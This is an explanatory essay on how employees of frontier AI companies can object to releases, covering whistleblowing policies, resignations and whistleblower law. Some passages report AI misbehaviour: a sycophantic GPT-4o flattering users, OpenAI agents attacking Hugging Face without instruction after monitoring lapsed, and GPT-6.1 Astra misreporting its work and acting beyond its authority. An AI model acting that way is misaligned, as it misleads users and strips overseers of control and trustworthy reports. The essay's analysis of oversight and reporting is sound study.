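A test can block a release even when the people who run it have no authority to do so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's safety tests as "blocking evaluations", which a model has to pass before launch. The engineer's best chance of delaying the release may have come months ago, before anyone had committed to a launch date, when she could have tried to get her test added to the blocking evaluations.

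### From the engineer to the board

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, sets out where she can take her objection now. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in the ordinary discussions around research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of background knowledge. So she starts with her manager, who has a duty to listen and to pass serious issues on promptly. Her concern could stop there even if everyone acts in good faith, because her manager may believe that another team's safeguards cover the gap, and he may also have promised the Thursday date himself.

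If he does nothing, she can go to the Compliance team at any time, under her own name or anonymously through the Integrity Line, a reporting service that OpenAI opened in April 2024. Compliance reviews the concern with people who know the subject to find out "whether the right decision makers are making or have made" the decision, and whether they had enough information. This is a narrower question than whether the decision is right. If the launch managers know the test is unfinished and have chosen Thursday anyway, Compliance can conclude that the proper people have made a business decision and close the matter. Her managers do know, so her concern will most likely stop here.

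OpenAI states that a review of this kind is not a formal investigation. It reserves investigations for misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. An engineer who reports that a test is unfinished therefore gets a review, while one who reports that managers are knowingly skipping a test required by the Preparedness Framework is alleging misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadlines for reviewing safety concerns, so the review could easily end after the model is released. The engineer can't simply choose the more serious allegation, though, because OpenAI does not protect people who make reports they know to be false or misleading.

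Compliance may instead pass her concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The advisory group could end the matter by deciding that the framework doesn't apply, and the chief executive could launch even if the group recommended a delay.

The board committee could then reverse the decision, but only if somebody tells it in time. In late 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that staff could report to a board member or board committee. The January policy doesn't list the board among the places where staff can take a concern, and it lets Compliance decide whether a safety concern reaches the board. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, found that employees who disagree with an outcome have no way to appeal and no direct route to the committee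 (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). The engineer could write to the directors uninvited, as the dismissed safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni did.

Only her manager and the people running the launch are likely to act before Thursday. The later stages suit slower problems, such as months of weak monitoring.

### What the three companies let staff report

OpenAI has published its whole whistleblowing policy, Anthropic has published part of its rules, and Google DeepMind's detailed rules are internal. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the document Anthropic released in December 2025. Google DeepMind described its arrangements in answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

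| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may staff report? | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover other matters | Breaches of the law or its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about AI |
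| To whom? | For safety concerns: colleagues and managers, Compliance or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | A board member, an ethics officer, compliance, legal or personnel staff, or an outside body |
| Anonymously? | Yes | Yes, through an outside company's reporting tool | Yes |
| Who investigates? | An internal team for misconduct; Compliance reviews safety concerns with experts | Presumably the officer who receives the report | A reporting function that can act without management's approval |

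AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. It had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the previous version, which OpenAI said it was already revising, and judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight. AIWI considers the new response times a major improvement, but they appear only in the misconduct procedure, so they are less useful to someone worried about a launch.

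Two passages in the policy bear on internal critique. In the first, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for ordinary disagreements, but it can't settle an internal critique, because well-meaning people can debate a release thoroughly and still approve something that conflicts with their mission. In the next paragraph, OpenAI says staff should raise concerns about its "ability to carry out our mission", so an engineer who argues from the mission is doing what the company has asked her to do. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), was more encouraging and told staff that raising concerns helped advance the mission.

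Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It lets employees report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic keeps revising. When Anthropic loosens a rule, as it did in February 2026, staff can report fewer things as breaches. They could still report, for example, that the company had relied on the marginal-risk argument without the board's approval. An employee who thinks a release is reckless but within the rules has to use one of the unpublished policies. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its reporting policy covers credible safety concerns of that kind, but only employees can check this.

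The Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan when Anthropic published the document) receives these reports but has also helped approve deployments, so an employee might be reporting a doubtful release to someone who approved it. Sending complaints about the officer to the president helps, but an employee may not know whose decision she is complaining about. Anthropic has promised to monitor and review how well staff follow the reporting policy, including through some external reviews. According to AIWI, it was the first frontier AI company to make a public commitment of this kind.

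Google DeepMind gave the most generous answers on timing. It said it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that people may go to their superiors or to regulators if it misses those deadlines. When the institute asked for a public policy, Google DeepMind cited Google's code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies. AIWI says the company hasn't published its policy or has published only fragments, which may be consistent with that answer because AIWI was looking for the detailed rules.

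Companies' self-reported answers may be unreliable. All four companies that answered the institute's question about independence, including OpenAI, chose the strongest option, that their reporting function can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. When AIWI examined OpenAI's policy two months later, it found the function's independence from executives unclear. AIWI might well have similar doubts about the other companies if it could read their policies.

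A good policy also does little if staff are afraid to use it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's rules. It also reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first complained internally. But most people complain internally first anyway, as they did in 75 per cent of the successful cases in 2021. The two percentages describe different groups, so nobody can use them to calculate how much complaining internally adds to the risk of retaliation. It probably adds some, because an employer can't punish somebody it doesn't know has complained.

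### Testers who felt that something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A week later OpenAI published an unusually frank account of how the update had passed its review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and people sometimes give better ratings to a model that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

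Before the launch, OpenAI had evidence of three kinds:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, were less happy. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

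Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because of the testers' impressions. It launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call", and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

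OpenAI says it weighed the testers' doubts before deciding, but the testers had no power to block the update. OpenAI's account doesn't show that any of them asked to block it, so this wasn't really a case of managers overruling dissenters. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user comparisons more weight than the testers' judgment. But that is easy to say in hindsight, and a company that held back a model every time a few testers felt uneasy might never release anything.

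But OpenAI had reason to discount the good numbers even before the launch. Its automated tests weren't designed to detect sycophancy, so passing them was little evidence against what the testers had noticed. The user comparison was misleading, because people tend to like flattery. As at Thiokol, the people with doubts had to prove them, and they couldn't do so with the available measurements.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative or users seemed happy. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop releases.

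### Two emails about monitoring

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times reported the exchange in late September, in an article that DT Next republished.

The Times's journalists saw the messages, which makes this much better evidence than a recollection. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, which the company had dismissed or acted on too slowly.

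Executives read and answered the two employees' emails. OpenAI also invites complaints like theirs, since its January policy lists weaknesses in monitoring among its examples of safety concerns. The article doesn't mention whether they also tried the Integrity Line, and it might not have helped. According to OpenAI staff, Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. Compliance could have closed the matter if the right people had already made the decision knowing the facts.

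OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They also attacked other organisations, although nobody had instructed them to. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs of trouble, and that its on-call staff investigated an alert in June and decided not to stop the test.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said that OpenAI kept improving its security but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. As reported, he didn't dispute that the exchange took place. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests. Readers may want to bear this in mind, though it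 doesn't change what the emails say.)

It is unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, thinks OpenAI could have prevented it by catching related activity in May, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That is plausible, but OpenAI's monitoring did produce an alert in June, and the people who received it let the test continue. They apparently had the authority to stop the test, which the two employees lacked, but such authority helps only if the people who have it recognise the danger and are willing to delay the work.

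In August, OpenAI said it had begun monitoring its new Astra model whenever it acts on its own, including during training and testing, according to a CNBC report that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reproduced. The two employees seem to have wanted roughly this, but it came after the attack.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. At times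 it used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a lazy model that gives up at every obstacle and one that gets past every obstacle but may do things nobody has authorised. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting honestly on its work.

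The decision was a setback for OpenAI, coming a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. It therefore gave up only one version of a product, which is much easier than giving up a line of research.

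The researchers may simply have reported their results to people who were ready to act on them, in which case the process worked well enough that nobody had to dissent. The press accounts don't describe a quarrel between researchers who wanted to stop and managers who wanted to launch.

### Why the objection worked this time

GPT-6.1 Astra's testers had measurements that supported their objection. In 2025 the measurements had favoured the launch, and the GPT-4o testers could offer only a feeling against it. The two employees who wrote about monitoring were in an even weaker position, because they were objecting that OpenAI wasn't watching its models closely enough, and better monitoring would have produced the evidence they needed. Anyone who objects early to missing evidence has this problem, and a company that considers only results will tend to hear them too late.

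Written standards do not fully explain how these cases turned out. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update, and it listed poor monitoring as a safety concern when, according to the two employees, it was neglecting monitoring. In neither case did it have a way to make meeting the standard a condition for going ahead. Its promise after the GPT-4o episode was an attempt to create such a condition, at least for releases. Seventeen months later, deception was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The promise may have contributed to that decision, but this is only a reasonable guess.

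A standard works best when doubt is enough to trigger it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and had therefore expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Nobody had to prove the model was dangerous. The two employees would have had a far stronger case if OpenAI had similarly required a test to stop whenever it couldn't show that the monitoring was adequate.

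Jain's position probably mattered too, because an objection from the head of safety systems is harder to ignore than one from two employees with no say over the schedule. But the press accounts don't make clear who made the final decision, or whether Jain could have blocked the release if the chief executive had wanted it.

The effect of the public incidents is the hardest thing to separate from all this, but they didn't stop OpenAI from releasing powerful models. On 3 September, well after the attack on Hugging Face, it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. Less than four weeks later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse on honesty and on staying within its authority. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure both times, so the comparison suggests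 that the test results determined which model it held back.

But the pressure wasn't constant. In the weeks between, OpenAI disclosed more incidents and paused training of its most capable models. The incidents probably also made a bad result count for more. An AI system exceeding its authority might have seemed tolerable in the spring. By late September, that failure had kept OpenAI in the news all summer, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on it. Competition doesn't seem to explain the change. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down.

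The most likely explanation is that the incidents made OpenAI's leaders willing to give up a launch over safety, and the test results gave them a reason to give up this one. This is only a judgement, based on three cases at one company. If it is right, the same results might not have stopped the release a year earlier.

The type of deployment also differed. LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI applies "an extremely high bar" when it ships models to users, though it also wants them to be safe inside the company. The two employees were worried about tests, where the bar was evidently lower. According to the Journal's article, many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. An employee who objects to a test run may therefore have the weakest standard to cite, even though OpenAI's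 models have done some of their worst damage in that setting.

OpenAI has since begun to raise that standard by requiring engineers to use stronger security measures in testing and adding a monitoring system meant to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. Staff will still have to decide, as they did in June, whether an alert is serious enough to stop a test that a launch depends on.

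## Resigning, warning the public, and legal protection

An employee whose internal objection has failed can keep arguing, leave, or take the matter to someone outside the company. If she leaves quietly, as Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, perhaps only her managers learn why. If she publishes her reasons, she is also trying to influence her former colleagues, and often the public. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and she can do that while keeping her job.

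These choices differ most in what other people learn from them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he published his judgement of two companies but hardly anything an investigator could check. If an engineer tells California's attorney general that her company skipped a test it had promised to run, that claim can be checked, though the public may never hear of it. Whistleblower laws protect people who make certain disclosures to certain recipients. They generally don't protect anyone for resigning in protest or publishing an opinion.

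### Whether to stay

People who stay at a company whose decisions trouble them often reason roughly like this:

1. If I left, the company would hire somebody who cares less about the danger.
2. I can still influence decisions from inside.
3. My resignation would tell outsiders little that they don't already know.
4. The company would lose knowledge that helps to make its systems safer.
5. So I do more good by staying.

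Whether a replacement would care less depends on the job. People who apply to run safety evaluations mostly care about safety, so the company could probably find another careful evaluator, though perhaps not quickly. Coxon worked on pretraining, where applicants' views of the danger presumably vary more. But a replacement's lack of concern matters little unless the employee who left had influence. If Coxon's concern never altered a training run, a less worried successor would have produced the same model.

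An employee can easily overestimate her influence, especially when her shares are about to become valuable. She can roughly test it by listing the decisions of the past year that would have gone differently without her. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had enough standing to get a reply, but by their account nothing changed. An employee whom the company badly wants to keep has leverage because she could leave, as Hirschman described, but she loses it when she resigns.

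Outsiders can learn more from a resignation when the person gives something up, because somebody who didn't believe in the danger would be unlikely to do that. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI a month after Kokotajlo, soon had a job at Anthropic, so an outsider could read his departure as a judgment of OpenAI but hardly of the whole industry. Coxon, by contrast, said he was leaving the industry altogether.

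A public resignation is evidence that the employee really thinks the company is reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that each year 5% of employees who think their company is reckless resign and say so publicly, while 0.5% of the others leave for a different reason and make the same accusation. An outsider who hears of such a resignation should then multiply the odds that the person believes the accusation by ten. How much the outsider learns about the danger itself depends on how well employees can judge it. Later resignations also add less, because once everybody knows that many AI researchers are frightened, they learn little from hearing about another.

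A company loses knowledge when a specialist resigns, and sometimes it loses several specialists, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team. But a specialist who leaves can't see the next model's test results, and what she remembers about the last one goes out of date within months. She can still use her general understanding to advise governments or outside researchers, if her confidentiality agreement lets her say enough to be useful.

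Some people don't see the choice as a question of consequences. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams, writing in 1973, thought that a theory which tells George to accept for that reason leaves out his integrity, the connection between what he does and what he most deeply believes. Coxon's explanation was somewhat similar. He said he didn't want to take part in the industry's rush to build systems that improve themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Greek site Reporter.gr.

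Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he also conceded his departure would not slow the race, and presented it as adding one more insider's voice. His concession seems about right, since someone else takes over a pretraining researcher's work within a week.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as writing that Anthropic is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc presents the two men as reaching opposite conclusions from the same reasoning. Their jobs could explain much of the difference. Coxon's work made models more capable, which he thought was happening too fast, while Hubinger works on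 the problem he says nobody has solved. If the premises above are right, the case for leaving is stronger for people who do Coxon's kind of work.

Resigning is a poor way for the engineer with the Thursday release to challenge it. If she resigns on Wednesday, the test will still be unfinished on Thursday, and the company will have one fewer person who knows how to finish it.

### Five departures

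| Who left, and when they said why | What they appealed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | The company's mission and its priorities | A board safety committee eleven days later |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, January 2025 | The danger of the race between all laboratories | No change that anyone has traced to him |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | The company's own rules for advertising | OpenAI went on with the advertising |
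| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The difficulty of acting on one's values | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause about two weeks later |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The danger of racing to superintelligence | Company leaders called for slower development within days |

Leike raised his objections inside OpenAI before he resigned. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was judging OpenAI by its own values, because it had said that its purpose was to build AI safely. He also told the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

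Adler left OpenAI quietly in November 2024, after four years, and publicly explained why two months later. He called the race to build artificial general intelligence a very risky gamble and said that no laboratory had solved alignment. He thought that even a company that wanted to be responsible would face rivals willing to cut corners. His criticism applied to the whole industry, so OpenAI could not have addressed it by keeping its promises better.

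Hitzig, an economist, resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave her reasons in a New York Times essay. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the model's answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override the rules. Of the five, hers is the most useful internal critique because she identified a decision, the company's own standard, and what would lead the company to break it. Its weakness is that she was predicting a breach, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had not broken its promises.

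Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that the world was in peril from several connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen, at Anthropic and elsewhere, how hard it is to let values govern actions. The letter moved many readers, but it didn't name a specific decision for Anthropic to reconsider.

Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he thought its efforts were sincere. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to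 build such AI first. He called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat, and asked researchers elsewhere whether they meant to keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

### What Coxon's resignation caused

Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September. Four days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the effort, according to The Irish Times. The resignation may have influenced these executives through staff, who were urging executives to pause that week. Altman spoke to employees about slowing down before Amodei published his essay.

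But Amodei had taken much the same position in July. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* points out that he, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about giving society the option to buy time. Coxon can't have caused their view, because they had already signed the statement.

The attack on Hugging Face also makes it harder to tell who influenced whom, because it probably made everyone more worried. Coxon told reporters that incidents like it had increased his fears. Nine people said that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the attack to discuss what to do. If one event frightens both a researcher and his chief executive, the researcher's resignation and the chief executive's essay may well come in the same month even if neither man has read what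 the other wrote.

Coxon probably affected when the leaders spoke and how many people listened, but had less effect on what the leaders thought. Dated drafts of Amodei's essay would help settle this. Sharma's letter came about two weeks before Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, and nobody supposes that he caused that. The timing in Coxon's case is no better as evidence just because Coxon wanted what followed.

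It is also unclear whether Leike's resignation prompted the board's new committee. The committee was the sort of thing he might have asked for, but the board could also have been responding to other events. Sutskever had left the same week as Leike, the press was reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements, and OpenAI said it had begun training its next frontier model.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it and strong financial reasons not to. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but they wrote that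 confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared came from legal conduct.

They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by withholding shares that a person has already earned.
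2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, letting current and former staff raise risks with the public and with those same bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

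The signers accepted that people should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. So the fourth principle describes a last resort, though the employee would presumably decide when the other processes had failed.

The most common complaint was that the letter gave few specifics. It named no model, incident or decision, so readers could not learn from it what OpenAI had done wrong. This complaint has some merit, because a general warning is much harder to check or act on than an account of one bad release. But some signers were still employed and others had signed confidentiality agreements, so the conditions they were protesting made it dangerous for them to give specifics. Their demands also concerned procedure, and a reader can judge whether employees should have an anonymous route to a regulator without knowing what the first employee would report.

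Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, raised a more interesting objection. He supported whistleblower protection in general but thought the letter was a serious mistake, because colleagues would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive discussions if those staff claimed a right to publish what they heard. This is a real problem. The engineer with the unfinished test knows about it only because people talk in front of her, and they may stop if they expect their remarks to be published. The objection is strongest against the fourth principle and barely applies to the second, since a confidential report to a regulator doesn't make anyone's remarks public.

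### Using OpenAI's charitable purpose

Former employees appealed to a company's stated values most effectively in 2025, when the value they cited was also a legal duty. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which later controlled the company that sold its products. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the non-profit give up that control in return for a large shareholding.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Adler and Kokotajlo, asked a federal court to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. They argued that the non-profit's control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had told staff so when recruiting and reassuring them. Unlike outside critics, they could describe firsthand how managers had explained the structure's purpose.

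Several former employees also joined law professors and AI researchers in an open letter that month to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its title, *Not For Private Gain*, echoed OpenAI's founding document, which says that the corporation is not organised for the private gain of any person. The argument was simple:

1. OpenAI's non-profit must pursue its charitable purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
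2. Control over the company developing that technology is its best means of doing so.
3. No sum of money would let the non-profit serve the purpose as well.
4. So it may not sell the control.

The third step is the weak point. OpenAI could argue that a very rich foundation would do more good than one that controlled the company, and that the company needed a conventional structure to raise money for its research. According to the letter, though, a foundation can give grants for health or education but can't use them to stop its own former company from releasing a dangerous model.

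On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The attorneys general could go to court over the charity's assets, so their views probably mattered most, and the former employees helped by giving them evidence and a clear legal theory. Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI. The employees' victory was partial, because OpenAI still replaced its limits on investors' profits with ordinary shares and completed the restructuring that October on the terms already described.

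### What California protects

In most of the United States, private employees have no general protection for reporting that a lawful product is dangerous. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees and that most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York is an exception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap for employees of frontier AI companies.

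The provision of California's SB 53 most useful for internal critique is outside its whistleblower section. It requires "large frontier developers" to publish and implement a safety framework, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* summarises. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that doesn't comply with its own framework breaks the law. California already protected employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior, so it now protects employees who report a breach of the framework. SB 53 also forbids these developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so staff can correct such statements to a government body and keep their legal protection, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

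A narrower rule covers dangers that break no law. It protects only a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights that causes damage or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that hurts someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. LawAI thinks the definition could cover anyone working on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

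The danger has to be large, too. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition of a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
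- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI finds several odd gaps in the rule. It might not cover a model that would cause hundreds of separate deaths over months, because there is no single incident. The same might be true of a huge cyberattack that a person directs. An employee also has to estimate whether a risk that nobody has measured would hurt 40 people or 60, and may decide to keep quiet. New York, by contrast, protects people who report a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

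A covered employee can report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, they must pass reports and responses to officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This gives concerns a legally required route to the board, whereas OpenAI's own policy leaves that to its Compliance team. But because the board may legally be updated only once a quarter, a concern that the engineer reports on Monday could reach the directors well after the model has gone on sale.

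An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or breach is real. If she reports an honest hunch and the company works out who she is, she may have no claim. LawAI adds that the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

If the company punishes a protected report, the procedure favours the employee. She has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for independent reasons. Under the text on FindLaw, she can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The court has to consider whether her treatment would frighten other staff, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.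 If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

A lawsuit by the employee is the only serious deterrent, because state fines are small. The labour commissioner can impose up to $10,000 for each violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes.

Early drafts of SB 53 protected far more people, including contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, who do much of the model testing. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because the law protects every employee who reports a breach of the framework. Critics who focus on covered employees and the 50-person threshold tend to overlook this protection. Sayidali and colleagues, for example, write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures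 only above the catastrophic threshold.

### What Europe protects

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people and more ways of speaking out. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law in the areas it lists. It also protects relatives and colleagues whom an employer might punish instead of the whistleblower. LawAI thinks covering relatives matters for AI because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in the industry.

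Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. According to the European Commission, this protection applies from 2 August 2026. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure their models. Reckless behaviour that would be lawful in most of the United States may therefore be illegal in Europe. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, even if it complies with their wording, which should help an employee whose company exploits a loophole.

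In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened an online tool for reports. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents, stay anonymous, and exchange messages with the officials handling their report. The legal protection came about nine months later, in August 2026. Until then, the Commission could only point out that other EU laws, such as those on product safety or data protection, might cover some reports.

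Under the directive, an employee can report to an authority without telling her employer. She is still protected if she goes to the press after an authority has received her report and failed to take appropriate action in time, usually three months. She can also go to the press immediately and keep her protection if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that the authority would ignore the report or expose her to retaliation. This conditional protection is fairly close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter.

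Most people who build frontier models work in California or London, outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, which can investigate what she tells it, but European law probably wouldn't stop an American employer from dismissing her under American law. Britain has its own whistleblowing statute.

### The federal bill

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Democrat, and four others. The bill went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect staff who report violations of law or "failures to respond to substantial dangers" to public safety, public health or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce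 AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons' office.

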